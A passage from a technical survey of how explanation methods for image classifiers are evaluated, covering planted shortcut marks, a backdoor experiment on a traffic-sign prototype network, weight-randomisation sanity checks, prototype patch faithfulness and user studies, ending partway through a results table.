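x and x′ are the two inputs, and r and r′ are their residuals, which are the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the labelled class's entry. With two classes, a residual always points along (−1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on the label, so the first cosine is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. Pixel values are normally zero or more, so the second cosine can't be negative, and images with the matching label always rank above the rest. With more classes, the first cosine still can't be negative when the labels match, but it can be positive when they differ.

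A poor classifier can therefore get a perfect result. Logistic regression was only 35 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, yet gradient cosine similarity passed the class test 100 per cent of the time. Listing the training images of the predicted class first, in random order, would do equally well without any information about influence. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the cosine version of TracIn was almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining.

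A correct ranking can also fail the class test. Some of the training images that most helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish were photographs of dogs, and a list with one of those dogs at the top would count as a mistake. The test is uninformative for a Nadaraya-Watson head because support influence, calculated for the predicted class, is positive for every image of that class and negative for all the others.

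The subclass test is harder to pass by using the label, and the residual cosine alone scored about chance. However, the distance between raw inputs scored 0.644 on average, slightly higher than the distance between last-layer embeddings, even though it doesn't use the model. A model trained only to separate A from B may also treat cats and frogs alike, in which case a frog could be the right answer. When Hanawa and colleagues plotted the models' activations, they found fairly clear clusters of subclasses for handwritten digits but only vague ones for CIFAR-10. They describe both tests as minimal requirements for plausibility and use a separate test for faithfulness.

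Success on the class test may also depend on the experiment. Yolcu and colleagues ran it with a larger network on Animals with Attributes 2, a collection of animal photographs. DualDA, the newer version of DualView's ranking, scored perfectly, but most of the other methods, apparently including gradient cosine similarity, scored below 0.2.

### Changed labels and marked images

In another test of DualView, Yolcu and colleagues changed 30 per cent of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits and 3 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, where a higher rate had made training difficult. The task was to find the mislabelled images by ranking the training set. Influence functions scored 0.991 on the digits and 0.907 on CIFAR-10, where 1 is a perfect score. Mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, so the property that made influence functions do badly on the class test helps them here.

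The usual way to find mislabelled images is to rank training images by self-influence, an image's influence on its own prediction. Gradient cosine similarity can't do this because every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself. On the animal photographs, most methods found mislabelled images reasonably well, but representer points did not. The test measures whether a method can find unusual images in the whole training set, which is different from ranking images for one prediction. Listing the images with the highest training loss might work nearly as well.

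The test with a planted mark is closer to explaining a prediction. Yolcu and colleagues added a frame and a small central square to 30 per cent of the training images in one class of each dataset (the 2s among the digits, the birds in CIFAR-10). If the network learns to associate the mark with birds, the marked training images should rank highly when the mark causes it to classify a test image as a bird. Influence functions scored 0.000, although the CIFAR-10 version used only 72 test images. In a similar test on the animal photographs, DualDA scored perfectly, representer points scored about 0.2, and the other methods failed almost completely.

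Influence functions may still have estimated leave-one-out influence correctly here. About 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training birds had the mark, and a network trained without one of them would still have learned it from the rest. Each marked bird's leave-one-out influence could therefore be close to zero, even though together they caused the error. DualDA multiplies embeddings, so it can give every marked image a large contribution. The mark test therefore favours methods that share credit among similar images.

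Yolcu and colleagues compared nine methods using these tests and others that involved retraining. DualDA had the fourth-best average rank on the digits, the second-best on CIFAR-10 and the best on the animal photographs. It came third at predicting the results of retraining on random subsets of the animal photographs. Its results depend on how many training images the SVM uses, and the mark test worked better with more of them. Yolcu and colleagues report DualDA's rank with the best setting for each test, which someone who didn't know the right answers couldn't identify.

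### The red square

Bacha and George tested heatmaps on their sheep and cow classifier, which was trained on sheep photographs with a red square in the corner. The network mistook one sheep without the square for a cow. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal, while the influence heatmap, drawn over the training photograph with the highest gradient cosine similarity, highlighted the red square.

Grad-CAM couldn't have marked the square, because a feature map that detects red squares is close to zero everywhere in a photograph without one. It adds almost nothing to the heatmap, even if its weight is large. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a similar limit, because it passes relevance back through active units. An input gradient could be large in the corner, since making those pixels redder might raise the sheep score, but the viewer would see only a bright patch of grass, with nothing to suggest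 a red square.

The evidence here comes from the heatmap, not the ranking. Every sheep photograph in the training set had the square, so any ranking with sheep at the top would have had a marked photograph there. Gradient cosine similarity ranks images of the same class first almost automatically.

Bacha and George also varied how common the shortcut was. They took the dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10 and put a coloured patch in the corner of some of the dog training images. They trained a separate network for each of 17 proportions, from 0 to 100 per cent of the dogs, and tested it on ships with the same patch. As the proportion rose, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs. Accuracy on dogs without the patch fell only when nearly all the training dogs had it.

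For each proportion of patched dogs, they chose five patched ships and the ten most harmful training images for each ship. They drew influence heatmaps over those images, kept the brightest 10 per cent of pixels and measured the share that fell inside the patch. This share rose with the proportion of patched dogs, as it should if the heatmaps track the network's reliance on the shortcut.

The share could also have increased because more of the dogs had a patch to highlight, even if the heatmaps were no better at finding one. When 5 per cent of the dogs have a patch, rather than 95 per cent, most of the training images that could appear in the top ten don't have one. A gradient map might also highlight a bright square with sharp edges whether or not the network uses it. Putting the patch equally often on dogs, ships and cars would test this, because the patch would then not help the network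 predict the label.

### Sticky notes on stop signs

Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, a prototype classifier, to sort American traffic signs into five classes, with ten prototypes per class. Before training, they added a yellow square resembling a sticky note to images of stop signs. In one version every training stop sign had the square, and in another half of them did. In a third version, 15 per cent of the stop signs had the square and the label "speed limit". This third version is a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a mark that will later trigger a chosen error.

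In ProtoPNet's own heatmaps, only one or two prototypes in each network appeared to have learned the square, so deleting them should have solved the problem. Gautam and colleagues deleted them and retrained the last layer. The table gives accuracy on stop signs with and without the square.

| Training data | Test stop signs | Original, % | Suspect prototypes deleted, % | Last layer retrained, % |
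|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on all stop signs | with square | 100 | 21.6 | 88.8 |
| | without | 6.5 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Square on half | with square | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | without | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Backdoor | with square | 1.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| | without | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

In the first network, deleting two prototypes seemed to work until retraining increased the last layer's weights on the other eight. These must also have responded to the square, since accuracy on marked signs returned to 88.8 per cent while accuracy on clean signs stayed at 38.2 per cent. In the backdoor network, deleting the one suspect prototype made little difference even before retraining.

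Heatmaps from PRP, which traces a similarity back through the network, fit these results better. In the network trained with the square on half the stop signs, all ten stop-sign prototypes responded to the square, seven of them strongly. In the backdoor network, nearly all the speed-limit prototypes responded to it. The deletion experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on PRP's rules for dividing relevance. It doesn't show that the remaining prototypes were useless for recognising real stop signs, because every stop sign used to train the first network had the square.

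The maps also differ in how well they locate the pixels responsible for a similarity. Gautam and colleagues ran a pixel-restoring test on 50 stop signs, with and without the square. In both cases, restoring pixels in the order given by PRP raised the similarity to the prototypes faster than using the enlarged grid's order. The experiment also revealed two prototypes that responded strongly even to random noise and had apparently learned nothing specific.

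Gautam and colleagues couldn't remove the shortcut from the network, so they tried to remove the marked photographs from the training data. Each photograph has ten PRP maps, one for each prototype of its class. They used these maps to sort the photographs automatically into two groups, and compared several clustering methods with SpRAy, an earlier method that uses one relevance map per photograph. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the F1 score, which is 1 if a group contains all the marked photographs and no others.

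| Clustering method | Square on half | Square on 20% | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMSC, ten PRP maps | 99.4% (0.99) | 97.4% (0.93) | 99.4% (0.98) |
| Co-Reg, ten PRP maps | 99.6% (0.99) | 94.5% (0.86) | 99.4% (0.98) |
| SiMVC, ten PRP maps | 99.4% (0.99) | 98.0% (0.95) | 79.4% (0.60) |
| SpRAy, one relevance map | 64.7% (0.45) | 72.9% (0.04) | 97.6% (0.91) |

The F1 score matters most when few photographs have the square. If 20 per cent have it, a method that put every photograph in the clean group would be 80 per cent accurate without finding any of the marked ones. The best methods separated the groups almost perfectly, so the PRP maps contain information about the square. But someone still has to suspect that a class has a shortcut and decide which group to discard. These figures don't measure the accuracy of a network retrained on the cleaned data.

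### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023) presents a dataset of computer-generated birds for testing explanations. It has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Researchers can remove a part of a bird and render the scene again instead of covering the part with a grey patch. Every species has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these can't turn a bird into another species.

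Wolf and colleagues used the dataset to compare SIC with three other classifiers. One was a B-cos network without support images, and another was BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and adds up the results. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Completeness | Background independence | Contrastivity | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
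| B-cos | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| BagNet | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.94 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

Completeness combines several checks of whether the explanation includes the parts that matter and leaves out those that don't. Background independence measures resistance to distracting objects around the bird, and contrastivity measures whether the explanation changes as it should when the class changes. Correctness compares the importance the explanation gives each part with the drop in the classifier's output when that part is removed.

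SIC had the highest completeness, but BagNet did slightly better on the other measures. ProtoPNet's completeness was low mainly because its explanations gave weight to irrelevant parts. It scored above 0.9 on the measure's other three checks. Its correctness was 0.24, which means that its heatmaps poorly predicted which part's removal would affect the output most.

SIC's correctness was only 0.72, even though Wolf and colleagues had proved that its contributions satisfy all six of their axioms. The same proofs apply to the B-cos network, which scored 0.69. The proofs treat the weights of the B-cos layers as fixed for a given image, but removing a part from the image changes those weights.

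This can reverse a ranking in a single B-cos unit. If B is 2, the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and two parts of a bird supply the inputs (3, 2), the output is 3.21.

| Part | Contribution | Output after removal | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.93 |
| Second | 1.51 | 1.08 | 2.13 |

The first part has the larger contribution, but removing the second lowers the output more. Both contributions are exact and add up to 3.21.

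Other causes may also have lowered SIC's score. Wolf and colleagues suggest that their way of scoring parts lowered it, because they added up the pixel values in each part without adjusting for its size, so a large tail could outrank small eyes. They also appear to have used the opacity of the displayed map, which depends on the size of the weights, rather than the exact contributions covered by the proofs. Redundancy could also have lowered the score, because if the tail and the wings can each identify a species, removing either one changes little, however important both are.

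These scores concern the map over the test image. They don't show whether SIC's support images appear in the right order or whether the maps over those images are accurate.

### Planted and natural features

Planted marks are easier to find than most natural shortcuts. A red or yellow square has sharp edges, stays in roughly the same place and has little to do with the object. The networks could learn it easily, and researchers could count the highlighted pixels inside it. The habitat cues that Boneh Shitrit and colleagues found in their gazelle classifier were spread across the background and could vary with camera placement. Failing to find a bright square is therefore strong evidence against a heatmap method, but finding one is only weak evidence that the method would detect a habitat cue.

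Researchers who plant a mark in training images still need to check how much the network relies on it. The yellow square was clearly the main cue when every training stop sign had it. When only half of them did, the network could still recognise most stop signs by other features, and a heatmap that highlighted only the square would have missed those features.

The watermark that Gautam and colleagues found with PRP is a shortcut that nobody planted for the experiment, and it appears on 15 to 20 per cent of the horse photographs in Pascal VOC. It was easy to confirm because earlier researchers had already found it and because it is a compact piece of text, much like a planted mark. PRP's maps suggested that other horse prototypes responded to horses' mouths, their legs or the presence of a rider. The rider's role is harder to judge because riders often appear with horses and may help the classifier,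 but no one can say in advance how much of the similarity score a rider should explain.

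## Stress tests of prototype explanations and heatmaps

In a stress test, researchers change the network or the image, work out whether the explanation should change too, and compare the explanation before and after. They don't need to know the right explanation in advance.

### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew the heatmap for the same photograph. A random network has learned nothing from the training data, so a heatmap that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned. In the main version of the test, they started by randomising the last layer and worked back to the first, comparing heatmaps at each step.

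A second test changed the training data instead of the weights. A new network was trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. If a heatmap depends on the relationship between images and labels, it should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed the first. This method sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues found that these heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

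The results were mixed for methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value. A small example shows why:

| Pixel value | Gradient, trained network | Product | Gradient, random network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | −1 | −0.9 |

Both products rank the pixels in the same order if we ignore the signs, a correlation of 1, but the correlation is −0.5 when we include them. Similarly, the outline of a bird stayed visible in these heatmaps after several layers had become random, even though the correlation between signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. The maps from SimplEx and SIC involve a similar multiplication, so a recognisable animal in one of them is weak evidence that the network learned to recognise it.

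*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies the test to heatmaps of the distance between two embeddings, which are closer to what a prototype classifier needs. Randomising a single layer destroyed the structure of the heatmaps, whether the process began at the first layer or the last.

Hanawa and colleagues applied weight randomisation to rankings of training examples. For most scores, the rankings from the trained and random networks were unrelated. But for the distance between activations in all hidden layers and the dot product of last-layer embeddings, the two rankings had correlations above 0.7 on handwritten digits and a tabular dataset of vehicles. Digits with similar strokes may lie close together even in an untrained network, so a sensible-looking list of neighbours doesn't show that training shaped the list.

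### Disputes about weight randomisation

A heatmap can stay the same when a random network replaces the trained one because the correct heatmap is the same for both. In an image of a handwritten digit, only the digit should be highlighted, and even a random network may respond to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps should differ. One task joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network but only the espresso with the trained network, so it passed the test. The evidence consists of example heatmaps, but it shows that the choice of task can reverse the result.

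The test also favours noisy heatmaps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that heatmaps of unrelated noise get very low scores on SSIM, the measure of structural similarity that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare heatmaps. The test counts low similarity as a good result, so gradient maps benefit from being noisy. When Binder and colleagues replaced the highlighted regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation were better than gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the prediction, although weight randomisation had ranked guided backpropagation below gradients.

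Randomising from the last layer leaves much of the network intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no later layer can use it, so a faithful heatmap should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If one group of units has activations ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, then with random weights the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger group only about 3 per cent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising one layer may barely change the output, so a faithful heatmap should barely change either.

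Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but that the size of the effect shouldn't be used to rank methods. Some later studies measure the effect differently. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and reports similarity only after randomising the whole network. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) measures how much more complex a heatmap becomes when the network is random, which avoids comparing the two heatmaps pixel by pixel.

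The original version is still in use. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a crop disease classifier, using 40 images from four apple classes. The table shows the rank correlation with the original heatmap.

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

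The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its heatmap. The analysis by Binder and colleagues suggests another explanation, since most of the trained layers were still intact when the correlation was 0.81. The correlation dropped to 0.32 once randomisation reached the earlier blocks, so the heatmap depended on the learned weights in those blocks.

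Sometimes a failed test does reveal a fault in the method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that heatmaps from the SplitLRP method respond weakly to changes in the last three layers, and attributes this to gradients that grow out of control as the method passes them back.

### When similar embeddings do not mean similar images

Showing someone a prototype helps to explain a prediction only if the network's measure of similarity matches what looks similar to that person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patches that look alike have similar embeddings in ProtoPNet, and vice versa.

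For the first question, they compressed the training photographs of 100 species, chosen at random from the 200 in the bird dataset, into low-quality JPEG files. This could happen by accident if photographs came from different sources, and a person would barely notice the difference. They tested the classifiers both on photographs with the same species compressed and on the original photographs. In a separate experiment, they gave every training photograph a 50 per cent chance of being compressed.

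| Encoder | Half the species compressed in training: same species compressed in test, % | Half the species compressed in training: original test photographs, % | Random compression in training: same species compressed in test, % | Random compression in training: original test photographs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
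| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the 100 chosen species, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from them. With ResNet-18, accuracy on those species must have fallen by about 71 percentage points.

In the examples that Hoffmann and colleagues show, the prototype most similar to a compressed photograph scored much lower on the original, and another prototype often ranked first instead. The explanation still showed matching bird parts, with no sign that the match depended on compression.

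ProtoPNet had learned to use compression as a shortcut. An ordinary network could also have learned this shortcut from these photographs, but ProtoPNet's explanation should have revealed it and did not. A more precise heatmap might not have helped, because compression affects the whole photograph. Randomly compressing photographs during training removed most of the accuracy gap and made the similarities more stable.

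Patches can also have similar embeddings without looking alike. Hoffmann and colleagues found that deliberate changes too small for a person to see can make ProtoPNet match a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, while the predicted species stays correct. Training designed to resist such changes more than halved the share of photographs affected, but it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent. We can infer little from these deliberate changes about how often such mismatches occur in ordinary photographs. The compression result is more relevant to a hospital that collects scans from several machines.

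### Patches that appear to show background

*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the patches displayed for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree mark the pixels responsible for a match. ProtoTree arranges part prototypes in a decision tree. Both classifiers make heatmaps by enlarging a grid of similarities, and the paper compares these enlarged grids with PRP and with SmoothGrad multiplied by pixel values.

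For each heatmap, they deleted the brightest pixels in steps, up to 2 per cent of the image. The table gives the remaining similarity as a percentage of the original, averaged over all the steps, so lower values are better. All the classifiers used ResNet-50 as their encoder.

| Classifier and test images | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrad × pixel values | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
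| ProtoPNet, cars | 88.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95.0 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 90.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |

The enlarged grid performed worst in every test. With ProtoTree on birds, deleting the pixels the grid highlighted hardly affected the similarity. The differences were smallest on the cropped photographs, where the bird fills more of the image and highlighted pixels are more likely to fall on it.

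Xu-Darme and colleagues also counted the ProtoTree prototypes that appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5 per cent of the highlighted pixels were on the bird. The share was 35.4 per cent with the enlarged grid, 8.7 per cent with SmoothGrad and 0.5 per cent, a single prototype, with PRP. Someone who trusted the enlarged grid might therefore discard a third of the prototypes needlessly. In the sticky-note experiments of Gautam and colleagues, the same kind of heatmap had the opposite problem and failed to reveal most of the prototypes that responded to the yellow square.

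A patch that falls on the bird is plausible but not necessarily faithful. Relevance propagation tends to highlight areas with strong activations, so it could favour the bird regardless of what the prototype responds to. The deletion results are better evidence for PRP, because removing the pixels it highlighted lowered the similarity most.

When Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletions to 10 per cent of the image, the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes to their own source photographs fell below a fifth of its original value after less than 2 per cent of the pixels were deleted. For ProtoTree, the same drop required deleting about 7 per cent, which Xu-Darme and colleagues interpret as a sign that its prototypes depend on larger areas. The similarity formulas could also explain part of the difference. ProtoTree's formula, exp(−d²), falls to a fifth of its maximum at a squared distance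 of 1.6, while ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula does so at only 0.19. But ProtoPNet with a VGG19 encoder also required deleting about 7 per cent, so the formula cannot be the only reason.

### Changes outside the highlighted box

If a similarity depends only on the patch that ProtoPNet displays, changing the rest of the photograph should have no effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on the bird dataset. They took the prototype most similar to each test photograph, drew the usual box around the brightest 10 per cent of its heatmap, and altered only the pixels outside the box in a way intended to lower the similarity. They then measured:

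- **Location change:** 1 minus the area shared by the old and new boxes, divided by the total area they cover.
- **Similarity change:** the fall in similarity as a percentage of its original value.
- **Rank change:** the number of additional prototypes from other classes that became more similar to the photograph than the original top prototype.

Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they tested TesNet, which measures similarity by projecting a patch's embedding onto a prototype, and ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes. They also trained versions designed to depend less on the area outside the box. During training, they randomly covered parts of the images and, for all but TesNet, penalised differences between the full image's heatmap and the heatmap of the highlighted area alone. All the classifiers used ResNet-34, and the results are averages over three training runs.

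| Classifier | Location change, % | Similarity change, % | Rank change | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, extra training | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, extra training | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
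| ProtoPool, extra training | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, extra training | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

ProtoPNet lost nearly a quarter of its top similarity even though no pixel in the box changed. With a VGG16 encoder, which has smaller receptive fields, it lost only 7.0 per cent. This fits the argument that large receptive fields cause the problem, although the encoders differ in other ways too.

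The extra training helped ProtoPNet most and ProtoPool least, without lowering accuracy on unaltered photographs. Sacha and colleagues suggest that TesNet was more stable before the extra training because of its similarity measure, since removing its special training objectives made little difference. The figures show that the box can leave out pixels that affect the score, but they don't measure how much an ordinary change of background would matter, because the photographs were altered deliberately.

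### A proof that location can be lost

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, proved that enlarging the grid fails to locate the relevant pixels in some convolutional networks. Their counterexample has two layers, each with a 3 by 3 filter that copies only the value from the upper-left neighbour. The first layer moves a bright pixel from the top-left corner of a 3 by 3 image to the centre. The second layer moves it again, into the bottom-right cell of a smaller, 2 by 2 grid. The enlarged grid then highlights the bottom right of the image, although only the top-left pixel caused the response.

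This violates the dummy axiom, because irrelevant pixels get high values. Wolf and colleagues show that ProtoPNet's heatmaps also violate completeness and sensitivity. They violate completeness because their values don't add up to the distance the network uses, and sensitivity because the display cuts off pixels below a threshold. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it uses artificial filters and doesn't show how far a typical trained network moves its features.

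The proposed alternative, ProtoPFaith, estimates each pixel's Shapley value for the squared distance between the image and a prototype, and drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity so that the class score is a weighted sum of distances. Exact Shapley values satisfy all six axioms, but ProtoPFaith has to approximate them.

Wolf and colleagues compared the heatmaps by taking each prototype's source photograph, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and removing the highest-ranked pixels first. Their score becomes more negative as the distance rises.

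| Images | Enlarged grid | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

ProtoPFaith did more than a thousand times better on all three datasets. Xu-Darme and colleagues found much smaller differences between heatmaps, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. ProtoPFaith also has an advantage in tests that remove pixels, because its Shapley values are computed by removing pixels.

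ProtoPNet's heatmaps usually highlight a small spot, while ProtoPFaith's cover most of a bird's head and body and often much of the background. On the X-rays, the enlarged grid placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background, but ProtoPFaith showed that they responded to general anatomy, such as the heart and spine. If the broader heatmaps are right, a small box around a bird's head misrepresents the prototype, and a more faithful explanation will be harder to read.

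### Which replies answer which objections

PIP-Net, introduced by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues in 2023, addresses the gap between a network's measure of similarity and human judgments of it. Its training takes two altered copies of each image and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both. This should make the prototypes less sensitive to differences that people ignore, provided the alterations include those differences. The training does not limit which pixels a patch's embedding depends on, so the objections about location still apply.

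PIP-Net's prototypes can also be hard to interpret. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours. According to *Beyond Patches* (2025), which proposes a competing method, PIP-Net often fails to highlight meaningful or consistent regions when something covers part of the object.

Another reply is to tell people which kind of similarity a prototype uses. In 2020, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues proposed scoring each prototype by how much its similarity falls when they change an image's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. If changing the hue lowers a similarity from 6 to 2, and changing the shape lowers it only to 5.5, the prototype depends mainly on colour. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that these changes affect the whole image, so the scores don't require locating the patch correctly. The scores could show that two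 heads match in colour rather than shape, but they wouldn't directly show a dependence on compression unless someone also tested for it.

Restricted receptive fields address the objections about location. In PixPNet, and in IsoPartFormer when it scores a single part, pixels outside a known region can't affect the similarity, though the network can still respond to compression inside that region. The extra training that Sacha and colleagues used reduces the influence of outside pixels but doesn't rule it out. PRP and ProtoPFaith only change how the heatmap is calculated, so they can reveal that a prototype depends on the background but can't prevent it.

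### What passing a stress test establishes

Passing a weight randomisation test is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. ProtoPNet's enlarged grid would probably pass, because every similarity in it depends on the encoder's weights, yet it did badly in the deletion tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomising the weights and shuffling the labels as necessary but not sufficient checks, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Failing is stronger evidence against a method, but only if the correct explanation should have changed.

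Tests that alter the image have a similar limit. If Sacha and colleagues find a change outside the box that lowers the similarity, the box has left out something relevant, but if they find none, a different change might still have lowered it. Mathematical guarantees can cover every change up to a certain size, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a fast way to compute them for nearest-prototype classifiers. But these guarantees apply to the predicted class, not to the location of the matching patch. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, the patch moved from the head to the stomach while the predicted species stayed correct.

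## User studies and case reports

User studies measure at least three outcomes: which explanation people prefer, whether they can tell what the model predicted, and whether they notice when the model is wrong. People may like an explanation that makes a mistake look reasonable, so success on one outcome is weak evidence about the others. Case reports describe single predictions, usually ones the method's inventors chose.

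### Linking a region to a training image

Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, explain an ordinary network's prediction by marking a region of the test image and a matching region of a training image. For a convolutional network, the method has four steps:

1. Score each cell in the network's last grid by its contribution to the predicted class, and select the highest-scoring cell.
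2. Retrieve the 50 training images whose embeddings are closest to the test image's.
3. Find the cell in those images whose embedding is closest to the selected one, ignoring cells that score less than a fifth of the maximum in their own image.
4. Draw a box around each of the two cells.

A slower version divides images into segments of similar pixels instead of grid cells, so it also works for vision transformers.

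Kenny and colleagues' method searches only for similar embeddings, so the matching region may not be where the network learned the feature, although they describe it that way. In Park and colleagues' experiments, removing a photograph's nearest neighbours changed a retrained network much less than removing the images TRAK selected.

They checked whether the highlighted regions matter for classification in general by covering regions throughout the training images and training the networks further on the result. For birds, accuracy fell to 45.9 per cent when they covered the segments that supported the predicted class, compared with 61.6 per cent when they covered random ones. On ImageNet the figures were 65.7 and 68.4 per cent. This test doesn't tie any region to a particular prediction.

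In the user study, 163 people rated 24 incorrect ImageNet labels on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the label is correct) to 5. Each person saw a similar training image with every label, and also saw boxes for half of the labels. One group saw boxes for one half (set A), and the other group saw them for the other half (set B).

The main reported difference is that people rated the boxed images in set B higher on average than the boxed images in set A (1.93 versus 1.77, p = 0.03). The two sets contain different images, and people generally rated set B higher anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

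A later analysis compares the same four images from set B with and without boxes. The network had given these images wrong labels that people found fairly plausible, such as "lemon" for a pie decorated with lemons. Their average rating was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-tailed test, which would be about 0.07 in the usual two-tailed test. Kenny and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the ratings, so a new study needs to confirm the effect.

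They argue that the higher ratings are appropriate because the pictures are ambiguous. That seems fair for the pie, but the boxes still made people more willing to accept a label that is wrong according to the dataset. We can't tell from the study whether boxes help people separate right labels from wrong ones, because correct labels appeared only in eight attention checks.

Even so, it was much larger than the SimplEx user study, which Kenny and colleagues describe as a pilot with ten people and no control group.

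### Which explanation people prefer

People strongly prefer examples to heatmaps as explanations of a model's predictions on images. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed online workers a test input, the model's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 answers from 455 people about images, text, audio and heartbeat recordings. The examples were the training inputs whose activations in the network's last convolutional layer were most similar to the test input's.

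For small photographs from CIFAR-10, people chose the training examples in 89.6 per cent of the comparisons that included them. Grad-CAM++ came next at 50.8 per cent. People also chose examples most often for audio (70.9 per cent) and heartbeats (84.8 per cent). For text, they chose examples in only 43.7 per cent of comparisons and preferred highlighted words, probably because the nearest training sentences often seemed unrelated to the test sentence.

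These votes measure plausibility. Jeyakumar and colleagues point out that a heatmap for an aeroplane may highlight the sky when people expect it to highlight the plane. If the network did rely on the sky, the faithful heatmap would lose votes for revealing this shortcut. A photograph of a similar plane would look like a better explanation, even though it could have been retrieved because of its sky.

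### Noticing a wrong label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a classifier's labels. Each participant saw 30 images with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The study had 161 participants for ImageNet and 159 for dog breeds, with at least 30 in each condition.

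The image set contained equal numbers of correctly labelled photographs, mislabelled photographs, and photographs the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

| Explanation added to the label and confidence | ImageNet, % | Dog breeds, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation, a masking heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
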